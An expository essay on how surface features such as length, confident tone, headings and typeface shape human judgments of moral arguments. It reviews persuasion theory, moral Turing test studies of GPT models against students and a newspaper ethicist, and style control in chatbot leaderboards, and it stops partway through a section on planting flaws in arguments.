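# How Surface Features Shape Human Judgments of Machine-Written Moral Arguments

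## What do people judge when they rate a moral argument?

People increasingly put moral questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user may ask whether to report a friend's tax fraud, or ask for the best case against eating meat, and get several paragraphs of argument. Researchers who want to know how good these arguments are usually ask people to score them or to pick the better of two. Developers collect similar scores and train models to produce the answers that raters prefer.

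A reader may give a moral argument a high score because they followed the reasons and found that they support the conclusion, or because they already agreed with the conclusion. The argument's length, confident tone or neat headings may also have impressed them. To tell these causes apart, we need some terms from logic and the study of argumentation, and a theory of persuasion that psychologists developed in the 1980s.

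### An argument with a gap in it

An argument is a group of statements in which some, the premises, serve as reasons for another, the conclusion. The inference is the step from the premises to the conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly" is valid but not sound, because its first premise is false.

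Here is an invented moral argument, 37 words long:

> Convicted prisoners owe a debt to the society they harmed. A creditor may collect what a debtor owes. Society may therefore use convicted prisoners as subjects in drug trials, whether or not they consent.

Even if a reader grants both premises, the conclusion does not follow, because owing a debt does not make every way of collecting it permissible. A bank may sue a borrower who defaults, but it may not take one of the borrower's kidneys. To close the gap, the writer would need a further premise, such as "a creditor may collect a debt by any means, including the use of the debtor's body". That would make the argument valid, but almost everyone would reject the new premise and so consider the argument unsound. A reader could also dispute one of the original premises, perhaps because the prison sentence already settles the debt, but the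 gap would remain even if the writer answered that objection.

The same argument could also be written in 400 words, with the headings "The Debt", "The Right to Collect" and "The Question of Consent". The tone is firm, with a debt that is "undeniable" and a conclusion that "follows directly". Under the last heading, the writer grants that some people will object that prisoners keep a right over their own bodies, then dismisses the objection as sentimental. Like the earlier version, this one never explains why this way of collecting the debt is permissible.

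A surface feature is a property of a text that can change while its premises, inferences and conclusion stay the same. Headings and tone clearly qualify. The dismissed objection is a less clear case. It counts here only because the writer gives no reason for dismissing it. Giving a reason would add a premise and so change the argument.

### Rating, agreeing and changing one's mind

An experimenter could ask readers how good the prisoner argument is, ask them whether society may use prisoners this way, or measure whether the text changed their opinion. Measuring change requires a comparison with the readers' opinions before they read the text, or with the opinions of a similar group who never saw it. Studies often treat these three measures as one, but they can give different results. A philosophy teacher may give the long version a decent mark and reject its conclusion. Someone who already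 favoured harsh treatment of prisoners may agree strongly without having changed their opinion, and may rate the argument highly because of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid because one accepts its conclusion. Another reader may move from firm to mild opposition and still think the argument is poor.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports an experiment that measured agreement, argument quality and opinion change together, though on a university policy and not a moral question. At the University of Missouri, 145 undergraduates listened to a tape arguing that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They reported how far they agreed with the proposal and separately rated the quality of the arguments. Another 18 students, who heard no tape, served as the baseline for opinion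 change. On an 11-point scale, listeners rated the quality of the arguments that the experimenters had chosen as strong at 8.9 on average, and the weak ones at 4.5.

People's judgments of an argument can also affect their judgments of its author. The experimenters asked students how qualified the author was, "regardless of how you felt about what the author had to say". Half the students believed that a commission led by a Princeton professor had prepared the report, and the rest believed that a high-school class had. The rating was 5.7 for the class and 6.8 for the commission, while it was 4.9 for weak arguments and 7.6 for strong ones. Despite the instruction, the arguments affected the students' ratings of the author's qualifications more than the credentials did.

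### What "good" can mean

Writers of everyday arguments seldom aim at strict validity. "She promised, so she should come" gives a real reason, but a broken leg would defeat it. Logicians call such arguments defeasible and judge them by cogency, a looser standard. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) surveyed theories of cogency and rival standards, and divided argument quality into three kinds. These are logical quality, or cogency; rhetorical quality, or effectiveness with an audience; and dialectical quality, or reasonableness, meaning how much a text helps people resolve a disagreement. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls this the most commonly adopted taxonomy in the field, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same three kinds.

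Each heading is divided into parts. To try them out, three of the researchers each gave every text in a set from online debate sites fifteen scores from 1 to 3, covering every part, the three headings, and overall quality. The table paraphrases the parts and gives, for each one, the share of the 304 argumentative texts on which all three raters chose the same score.

| Heading | Part | A text does well if | Same score from all three |
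|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Local acceptability | each premise is rationally worthy of belief | 27.0% |
| Logical | Local relevance | each premise bears on whether to accept the conclusion | 32.6% |
| Logical | Local sufficiency | the premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion | 37.2% |
| Rhetorical | Credibility | the author comes across as worthy of belief | 37.8% |
| Rhetorical | Emotional appeal | it stirs feelings that open the audience to the arguments | 42.8% |
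| Rhetorical | Clarity | the language is correct, largely unambiguous and free of needless complexity | 29.3% |
| Rhetorical | Appropriateness | the language fits the issue and supports credibility and feeling | 17.4% |
| Rhetorical | Arrangement | issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order | 26.6% |
| Dialectical | Global acceptability | the audience accepts the choice of arguments and the way the author puts them | 31.6% |
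| Dialectical | Global relevance | it helps people to arrive at an ultimate conclusion | 21.7% |
| Dialectical | Global sufficiency | it adequately rebuts the counter-arguments one could anticipate | 44.7% |

The prisoner argument lacks local sufficiency because its premises, though relevant to the conclusion, do not support it well enough. Headings and a firm tone could raise the long version's scores for arrangement or credibility without fixing this flaw. The long version also dismisses an objection without rebutting it. That should earn no credit for global sufficiency, which requires a rebuttal, though a hurried rater might well give it some. A single overall score would not show these differences.

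The scheme does not fully separate the measures of the previous section either. Wachsmuth and colleagues define effective argumentation as persuading the audience or reinforcing existing agreement, so a text can count as effective without changing anyone's mind. In the lecture *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, Wachsmuth distinguishes more sharply between quality in theory, which depends on standards such as cogency, and quality in practice, which depends on the effect on people.

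In the 2017 scores, texts rated high under one heading tended to rate high under others. Ratings of cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match), and arrangement, which sounds like pure presentation, correlated with cogency at 0.55. Good order may make reasoning look better, but people who reason well probably also order their material well, and a correlation cannot separate the two explanations. Wachsmuth and colleagues leave cause and effect to later work.

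Agreement was highest on global sufficiency largely because most of the texts contained no rebuttal, and 231 of the 304 got the lowest score. On most parts, even three specialists with shared written guidelines gave identical scores to only about a third of the texts or fewer. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained a program to predict the scores from the wording alone, and found that the human raters differed more clearly from one another than from the program. They also reported a length bias in the collection. Some of the disagreement surely comes from carelessness or vague guidelines. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* argues that some also comes from real differences in the raters' values and life experience. This kind of disagreement is probably more common on moral topics.

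### Why there is usually no answer key

Graders can rarely check a moral argument against a right answer, as they can a sum, because the truth of its premises is often part of the dispute. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of an argument against the death penalty: everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life, and execution violates that right. The reasoning is clear and the conclusion seems to follow, but some readers will reject the premise that the right is inalienable, and nobody can settle the matter by looking it up. This is partly why theorists of cogency ask whether a premise is acceptable rather than whether it is true.

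In a Google DeepMind project, a mechanical check could identify dilemmas but not resolve them. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, wanted to train a model on real moral dilemmas and had a larger model extract 185 candidates from classic novels. They wrote each one as a situation plus two duties and passed it to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The solver confirmed for 156 of them that a person in the situation could fulfil either duty but not both. It could not determine which duty should win because, as they write, "normative reasoning lacks rule-based verifiers". The encoding had no way to express, for example, that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, so the choice fell to a judge with no formal constraints.

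Some moral arguments are better than others, even though there is no answer key for their conclusions. A reader can see that the prisoner argument skips a step without having a theory of punishment, and an experimenter can change the argument's style while leaving that gap in place. But readers routinely supply premises the writer left out. Someone who believes that criminals forfeit all their rights may fill the gap without noticing and sincerely report that the conclusion follows.

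### Two routes to persuasion

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) gives the best-known account of when readers weigh the reasons in an argument. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who take the model's central route accept or reject a claim by examining the arguments for it. Those on the peripheral route rely on cues, which are features other than the arguments, such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness. People take the central route when they have the motivation and the ability to think the message through. The routes are the ends of a continuum, and most reading falls somewhere between.

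In the exam experiment, an early test, researchers told half the students that the exam might begin the following year, when it could affect them, and the other half that it would begin in ten years. One tape made strong arguments, citing evidence such as rising achievement scores at universities with the exam. The other made weak ones, such as that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. Both tapes had eight arguments and were the same length, because a listener can notice how many arguments there are without weighing any of them. Argument strength had more influence on the students whom the exam might affect, while the prestige of the source made a significant difference only among the others.

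This research has a well-known weakness in how it defines a strong argument. Petty and Cacioppo counted an argument as strong if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes the central prediction true by definition, because it amounts to predicting that arguments that please thoughtful readers will persuade thoughtful readers. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) addressed the objection by having two judges assess the original exam arguments with a checklist of critical questions that did not depend on readers' reactions. The strong arguments did better, with about 3% of the answers counting against them, compared with 25% for the weak ones.

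The same paper then reports an experiment in which sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read a case for an oral final exam. Every version promised the same benefits, but half the students got versions in which the argument linking the exam to those benefits was flawed. In one, grades had risen by 34% after the exam was introduced, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The flaws made no detectable difference to attitudes, even among students who expected to take the exam themselves. With fifteen readers per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The thoughts the students wrote down are more informative. Only 2 out of 302 mentioned the planted flaws, which is very few even if half of those thoughts came from students whose text had none.

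Participants in that study did not read moral arguments. If the finding holds for such arguments, careful reading is not enough to expose a gap in the reasoning. People may judge whether an outcome is desirable without checking whether the reasoning supports it. A conscientious reader could reject the prisoner argument because its conclusion is horrible and never find the step that fails. The same reader might miss the same step in an argument for something pleasant.

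### When style is evidence

Relying on a cue can be reasonable rather than lazy. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two routes and treat both cues and arguments as evidence. In their example, an environmental specialist, Dr. Smith, says that freon destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. One listener agrees because they believe that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned. Another agrees because they believe that experts are usually right and Dr. Smith is an expert. Both use an if-then belief to get from evidence to a conclusion. On this account, relying on a cue is as reasonable as the if-then belief behind it.

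For prose style, that belief used to be fairly safe. A clear, well-organised essay took time, and usually some knowledge of the subject, so a reader could take the care in the writing as a sign of care in the thinking. Wachsmuth and colleagues note the same link in classical rhetoric, where clarity adds to credibility because it "indicates the arguer's skills". How much the sign is worth depends on how often bad reasoners manage to produce it:

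odds of good reasoning after seeing polish = odds before × (share of good reasoners who write polished prose ÷ share of bad reasoners who do)

If 60% of good reasoners and 20% of bad ones write polished prose (these numbers are invented), polish triples the odds that a writer reasons well. If everyone uses a language model and 95% of both groups submit polished prose, polish no longer changes those odds. Relying on polish to judge reasoning, which worked well for human essays, then leads readers into error.

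That argument rests on reasoning about how signals work, not on experimental results, and it has limits. More capable models may both write and reason better than weaker ones, in which case polish would still be of some use in telling their outputs apart. Style can also influence readers without any inference about the author, because they can mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they take in a text, for a sign of truth or quality.

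The argument is strongest when one model writes for whichever side a user assigns. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to argue dilemmas from five ethical frameworks, including Kantian duty and utilitarianism, and used the model itself to judge argument quality. The model came to write in much the same register for all five, with frequent use of "must" and "should". Firm wording would therefore not help someone choose between its Kantian and utilitarian answers. However, no human rated those arguments, so the study doesn't show whether readers would discount the tone or be misled by it.

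## Do readers rate machine-written moral reasoning above human writing?

Several research groups have asked people to rate moral reasoning by a language model and by a human without telling them which was which. Readers have usually rated the model's text at least as highly as the human's. One objection is that they were rewarding its style, and the experiments cannot settle whether that is true. The results also depend on who wrote the human text and on whether readers suspected a machine.

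### GPT-4 against philosophy students

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer's answers from a person's. A computer could fail a moral version of this test by giving better answers than people do. One remedy is to hide the source and ask the judge which answers are better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both tests with GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT.

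The researchers used ten short scenarios. Five involved moral offences, such as a robbery at gunpoint and the shooting of a dog, and five involved breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then picked the best answers, based partly on how much they agreed with them. The researchers asked GPT-4 the same question and kept its first answer each time.

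The readers were 286 US adults from a sample chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They saw the two answers to each scenario side by side, with no hint that a machine had written either. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which responder was more virtuous and which response they agreed with more, and they could choose "no preference". In the table, GPT-4's lead on a question is the number of pairs in which a reader favoured its answer minus the number in which the reader favoured the student's, averaged over all readers.

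| What readers compared | GPT-4's average lead (maximum 10) | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | Yes |
| More rational | 2.40 | Yes |
| Agree with more | 2.10 | Yes |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | Yes |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | Yes |
| Fairer | 1.12 | Yes |
| Better person | 1.08 | Yes |
| Less emotional | 0.34 | No |
| Less biased | 0.21 | No |
| More compassionate | −0.01 | No |

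"Reliable" here means a difference passed a strict threshold, which the researchers set because they ran ten tests at once. The small lead on bias would have passed the usual 5% threshold. Readers were evenly split on compassion.

Across all ten questions, the median reader leaned towards GPT-4 by 1.4 out of 10. The researchers also report an effect size of r = 0.64, which is large by convention. In this kind of test, r mostly reflects how consistently readers leaned the same way and is a poor measure of how far each of them leaned. The typical lean was modest. A reader who always expressed a preference would reach 1.4 by favouring GPT-4 in 5.7 pairs out of ten and the student in 4.3.

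The preference was stronger for the moral offences (a median lead of 0.90 out of a possible 5) than for the breaches of convention (0.40). So the overall result probably understates the preference on questions most people would call moral.

### What else differed between the answers

GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, a quarter longer than the students' average of 324. The gap would have been much wider if the researchers had not told GPT-4 to answer directly and stay under 600 characters. They didn't shorten its answers further because they wanted to preserve its natural way of writing. Instead, they varied the line spacing to make the difference less visible. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", which had opened nearly all of GPT-4's answers.

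The two answers about the robbery show how hard it is to tell what readers were responding to. In the scenario, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student wrote, in 46 words, that the robber hurt an innocent man, affected him "immensely" whether or not he fired, and took money from a "hard-working person" to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote 58 words, describing the threat as a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and adding that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm".

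These answers differ partly in their surface features. GPT-4 joins its points with "additionally" and "further contributes" and keeps an even, official tone, while the student sounds indignant. But GPT-4 also adds a premise that the student's answer lacks, by naming a right that the robber violated. The student relies on the victim being hard-working, which nothing in the scenario indicates. GPT-4's last point is also weak, because a robbery at gunpoint would be just as wrong if the robber meant to spend the money on rent. A reader could prefer GPT-4's answer for its tone, its length or its appeal to rights, and the ratings would look the same in each case.

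Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge this and call for repeating the study with answers of matched length. They note that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, because people use word choice to work out what a text means. They also suggest avoiding style altogether by collecting moral responses as illustrations.

The human authors were beginning philosophy students who had agreed to write a few sentences. Picking the best of their answers made the comparison fairer, but the machine answers were still compared with good student answers rather than practised moral writing. The study also used only ten pairs of answers. With 286 readers, we can be confident that people preferred these ten machine answers to these ten student answers, but much less confident about what would happen with another ten pairs.

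*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in *Scientific Reports*, which also published the original experiment, claims in its title that style causes the preference. Its abstract adds no evidence for this, since it restates the experiment's design and findings and reports no measurement of style. The original data cannot show it either, because wording, length and reasons all differed between the human and GPT-4 texts. Separating them takes an experiment that changes the wording and keeps the reasons fixed. The stylistic explanation is plausible. GPT-4 had its largest leads on seeming intelligent and rational, qualities that formal prose can easily suggest, though better reasons would produce the same pattern.

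### GPT-4 against a professional ethicist

If readers preferred GPT-4 only because the students were weak, its lead should disappear against an expert. Two research groups have used the same expert, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University. He answers readers' questions about their own moral problems in his *New York Times* column, *The Ethicist*.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that participants perceived GPT models as better at moral justification and advice than both a representative sample of Americans and Appiah. The study compared GPT-4o with Appiah's column. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that the period covered by GPT-4o's training data overlaps at least partly with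 the columns' publication dates, so the training data may have included some of the dilemmas, possibly with Appiah's answers.

A critic interviewed by Scientific American called it "wrongheaded" to assume that crowd workers' casual average judgment was more reliable than Appiah's own. This is a good objection to concluding from such ratings that the model gives better moral advice, but the ratings are still evidence of what readers prefer.

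Meincke and colleagues took twenty dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release, so that the model could not have learned the answers. They tried to reduce differences in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. Three groups then judged the advice without knowing its source: 100 members of the public recruited online, 69 MBA students, and a panel of 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), of whom 17 responded.

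Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4 and Appiah scored about the same, and the data make it unlikely that Appiah had a true advantage of more than about a quarter of a point. Other participants saw advice from both and had to choose the more useful piece, and they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. A forced choice can reveal a slight preference that doesn't show up on a seven-point scale, because participants cannot rate the two equally.

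The preference for GPT-4's advice was clearest among the public, who chose it 59.6% of the time. The MBA students chose it 51.3% of the time. Some of them seem to have rushed, because the researchers discarded 46 of their answers for taking less than 20 seconds but discarded none of the experts'. The experts chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them took part in this comparison, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about three quarters. The result gives no sign that experts preferred the human advice, but it is far too imprecise to show that they judged GPT-4's advice as the public did.

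A 57% share is a lead of 1.4 pairs in ten, the same as GPT-4's overall lead over the students in the earlier experiment. The two figures come from different questions, so the comparison is only rough. Still, GPT-4 did not lose to Appiah, who is a far stronger opponent than a first-year student, so the students' weakness as writers probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's good ratings.

It is less clear whether style explains these results. Using one example reply matches a writer's style only loosely, and the researchers say that participants judged the advice and its delivery together. In a later experiment with the same dilemmas, seeing the actual advice made people less inclined to choose the machine in four cases. These involved milder problems, such as whether one may move beach gear that someone has left unattended. In each, Appiah gave clear instructions, while GPT-4 stayed abstract.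 The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, but it suggests that readers are sometimes put off by a smooth answer that doesn't tell them what to do.

### When readers know or suspect that a machine wrote the text

That later experiment tested how knowing the source affects readers' judgments. Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people recruited online into three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and decided whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both pieces of advice, labeled by source, and picked the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and picked the AI's 53.7% of the time.

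The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to people discovering how good the machine's advice was, but they also acknowledge that the question had changed. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the second compared two texts. A person can reasonably prefer to consult a human and still find the machine's paragraph more useful.

The comparison between the labelled and unlabelled groups avoids this problem because both groups answered the same question about the same texts, and who saw the labels was random. Knowing that a machine had written one of the texts therefore lowered its score by about 7 percentage points.

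The label seems to have raised ratings of the human's advice at least as much as it lowered those of the machine's. Participants in these two groups also rated each piece of advice on a seven-point scale. By a rough estimate from the researchers' statistical model of those ratings, the label raised the rating of Appiah's advice by about 0.24 points and lowered that of GPT-4's by about 0.15. The decrease was not statistically reliable, and the whole analysis was exploratory. If the label presented Appiah as an expert, as the question to the first group did, part of the increase for him may reflect respect for expertise rather than a preference for people over machines.

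Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, let readers guess the source instead of telling them. The experiment used sixty scenarios of three kinds. Some had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. "Impersonal" dilemmas involved harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. "Personal" dilemmas involved the reader doing the harm directly, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. For each scenario, the researchers collected a yes-or-no verdict and a written justification from each of thirty people, and thirty more such responses from each of two versions of GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and davinci-003.

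Another 153 people, mostly British, each read about 45 of these responses one at a time. They knew that an AI had written some of them and earned five cents for every correct guess about the source. They also said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification, and the researchers averaged the two answers into one agreement score.

Readers guessed the source correctly 64% of the time in the davinci-002 set and 71% of the time in the davinci-003 set. Across both sets combined, they agreed less with responses they believed were machine-written, regardless of the actual source. This held in all three kinds of scenario, though in personal dilemmas the gap was clear only in the davinci-002 set.

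Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. The data fit that reading, but disagreement could also have caused the belief. Readers formed their beliefs about authorship while reading, and someone who finds a justification cold or foolish may conclude that a machine wrote it. The study of Appiah's column randomised the labels, so it is much better evidence that the belief itself lowers ratings, and it found a fairly small effect.

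### Length, typos and the first person

The GPT-3.5 responses were longer than the human ones, had fewer typing errors and used "I" less often. Garcia and colleagues found that readers relied heavily on all three features when guessing the source. They also noticed that the models tended to restate the question, so an answer beginning "it is not appropriate to" was a clear sign that a model had written it.

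The same features mostly did not predict whether readers agreed. Only one test was significant, for use of the first person in a set of rewritten machine answers. The results therefore do not support the paper's abstract, which lists length and typos among the cues that influenced agreement. The researchers conclude that these basic features of language do not affect people's moral reasoning.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the study measured agreement rather than how good readers thought the arguments were. Half of the agreement score depended only on the verdict, and slightly longer answers or fewer typos are unlikely to change readers' minds about whether to push a man off a bridge. A feature could also have opposite effects that cancel out. For example, a longer answer might seem better reasoned but also more like a machine's.

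The researchers sorted agreement by actual author and found that people preferred the human responses in scenarios without moral content, had no clear preference in impersonal dilemmas, and agreed more with the machine in personal dilemmas. To test whether language contributed to this, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to look human. They told it to keep the same ideas but use simple words, add an occasional spelling mistake, stay under 120 characters and imitate three examples from real people. Another 77 people then judged the rewritten answers alongside the human ones. These readers had more trouble identifying the machine's answers, and in personal dilemmas they agreed about equally with both sources.

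The researchers conclude from this that the machine "probably" owed its advantage to its polished language, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, they rewrote answers from davinci-002, which had no statistically clear advantage in personal dilemmas to begin with. Davinci-003 had that advantage, and they left its answers alone. Second, cutting a justification to 120 characters can remove some of its reasons, so some of the rewritten answers must have lost premises as well as polish.

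Davinci-003's advantage may have come mostly from its verdicts rather than its language. In personal dilemmas, it was less willing than the human respondents to approve of harming one person to save others. Most readers probably shared that reluctance, since people approved of these actions least. A model that gives the popular verdict more often will get more agreement, however it writes. Garcia and colleagues list this possibility among the study's limitations, because they did not sort the responses by type of moral reasoning. Their analysis of individual words is consistent with this explanation. Readers tended to disagree with justifications that used words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", which suggest weighing harms against benefits, and to agree with those that used "murder".

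### Why polish can help in one study and not in another

Readers clearly preferred GPT-4 to the students, slightly preferred it to Appiah, and had mixed reactions to GPT-3.5. Some of this variation must come from the models, and some from the questions, since usefulness, intelligence and agreement are different things to judge. But what readers believed about the source probably contributed too. A polished style may please readers directly and also make them suspect a machine, which counts against the text. Roughly:

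net effect of polish = direct appeal − (extra share of readers who suspect a machine × cost of suspicion)

Comparing the labelled and unlabelled versions of the advice suggests that knowing a machine wrote it lowers its score by roughly 7 percentage points. Suppose that formal wording makes an extra 30% of readers suspect a machine (this number is invented). The text would then lose about 2 points through suspicion, so formal wording would still help overall if its direct effect raised the score by more than 2 points. The true loss would probably be smaller, because these readers would only suspect that a machine wrote the text.

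In the experiment with the students, suspicion that a machine had written the answers could hardly have reduced any appeal that GPT-4's style had. When Aharoni and colleagues asked readers who they thought had written the answers, only 7 of the 286 mentioned a machine, and 153 said undergraduates. But once readers learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them identified it correctly more than half the time. About 70% cited word choice as a difference between the sources, and the same share cited length. The readers of GPT-3.5, by contrast, had to think about the source of every response they judged, so the same kind of polish would have counted against the text as soon as they noticed it.

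This account is a hypothesis, and no experiment has yet measured both effects of the same feature on ratings of a moral argument. But it suggests a problem with the usual advice to label machine-written text. Because a label doesn't indicate whether the reasoning is good, it may offset undeserved credit for polish in one case and lead readers to discount a good argument in another.

The models in these studies, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are several generations behind current systems, and Garcia and colleagues describe their own findings as a snapshot of one generation. They expect the effect of believing that a machine wrote a text to last longer than their other findings, because they attribute it to people's loyalty to other humans rather than to anything particular to GPT-3.5. Readers have changed too. Those who compared GPT-4 with the students had seldom talked to a chatbot in the previous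 month. People who now read machine prose every day may recognise it much sooner, but newer models may also give them better reasons. These changes push the ratings in opposite directions, so the old figures don't reliably show how large the preference would be today.

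## How can an experiment separate style from soundness?

Researchers have three main ways to test which differences between human and machine answers readers respond to. They can rewrite one argument in several styles, collect ratings of ordinary texts and adjust statistically for style, or plant a flaw in an argument and see whether readers rate it lower. All three methods can mislead, and researchers using any of them must also account for readers who already agreed with the conclusion.

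### Rewriting one argument

An experimenter writes a plain and a polished version of the same argument and randomly assigns each reader one to rate. With enough readers, the two groups will have similar opinions, education and patience. If the polished version gets clearly higher ratings, something in the text caused the difference.

The difference between two versions of an argument may not be one of style. Suppose the plain version says that prison "probably" deters burglars, and the confident version leaves out "probably". Leaving out that word turns a cautious premise into a stronger and more doubtful one. Cutting words is riskier, because reasons can disappear with them, as in the shortened GPT-3.5 answers. A language model that rewrites the prisoner argument in a more flowing style might even add the missing premise because the paragraph reads better with it.

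As a safeguard, an experimenter can ask people who will not rate the arguments to list the premises and conclusion of each version. If the lists for the plain and polished versions match, the rewrite probably kept the argument intact. The check has limits, because even careful readers may find different premises in a firm version and a hesitant one. The experimenter also needs many arguments and several rewrites of each, since a single polished version might do well because of one well-chosen phrase.

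The safest way to vary an argument's style without affecting its soundness is to change how the text looks and keep the words the same. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, gave 76 psychology students 64 syllogisms each. A syllogism is a short argument with two premises and a conclusion. Half the students read them in large, bold, black type, and the other half in a pale grey italic script that was hard to make out. The researchers estimated that a student would find a random valid syllogism more convincing than a random invalid one 74% of the time in the easy type and 64% of the time in the hard type. Guessing would give 50%. They had expected the opposite, because an earlier study had found that people reasoned more accurately when the type was hard to read.

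Because these versions differ only in typeface, their premises are the same, and any difference in readers' judgments can be attributed to typeface much more safely than it usually can to style. But typeface is very different from a confident tone or a set of headings, and an experimenter who wants to study those has to change the wording.

### Correcting for style with statistics

Researchers who already have thousands of votes on ordinary texts can try to subtract the effect of style instead. The best-known examples are chatbot rankings, which cover every kind of question and not moral arguments in particular. On the website that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a user asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on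 the gap between their ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a version with an extra term for style:

P(A beats B) = s(qA − qB + g(xA − xB))

Here q is quality, x is the amount of some style feature, such as length, and g is the weight that voters give to that feature. The logistic function, s(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), turns any number t into a probability, which is 50% when t is 0 and higher when t is positive. In a chatbot ranking, each model has one value of q, which stays the same from vote to vote. This helps in estimating g, because the same model writes longer answers than its rival in some contests and shorter ones in others.

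Suppose, with invented numbers, that argument A is weaker than argument B by 0.6 but has 2 more units of style, and that g is 0.5. The style term adds 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the total is 0.4 and A wins about 60% of the votes. With equal style, the total would be −0.6 and A would win about 35%. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) states the question that style control is meant to answer: "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

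LMSYS adjusted its model rankings for answer length, headings, bold text and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers being compared by their sum, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Style control has since become normal practice. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same leaderboard, now at Arena.ai, has used it by default since May 2025. Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, also has it on by default. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone.

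The adjustment can also remove real quality. LMSYS itself warned that length and substance may go together, for example when an answer to a reasoning question sets out its steps. Similarly, a moral argument gets longer when it answers the main objection. If A's 2 extra units of style in the invented case consisted mostly of such a rebuttal, 35% would underrate A.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) looked for signs of whether style merely distorts votes at Compar:IA, using 137,293 votes on French-language answers. If it does, adjusting for style should bring the ranking of models closer to their scores on ability tests, but it didn't. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of such tests. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, a difference that could easily be chance, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and features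 of the language. These results don't support the idea that an adjusted ranking is more accurate, but they aren't decisive, because the index covered only 38 of the 116 models and doesn't measure everything that makes an answer helpful.

The size of g also depends on which other variables the model includes. When the French researchers considered bold text alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in its use was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they included other formatting, and to 11% when they added length and features of the language. Writers who use a lot of bold also tend to write long answers with lists, so a model that includes all these features splits the association with winning among them. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. They say that finding out whether presentation itself wins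 votes requires an experiment that varies it while holding the content fixed.

The term q in this formula stands for everything voters reward apart from the measured style, which for moral arguments includes a conclusion they share. Style control could therefore remove all the effects of length and headings and still rank the argument with the most popular conclusion first.

### Planting a flaw

An experimenter who builds the mistake into an argument knows where it is, and so has an answer key of a limited sort. Compare these two invented arguments:

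> Any policy that punishes innocent people is unjust. This policy punishes innocent people. So this policy is unjust.

> Any unjust policy punishes innocent people. This policy punishes innocent people. So this policy is unjust.

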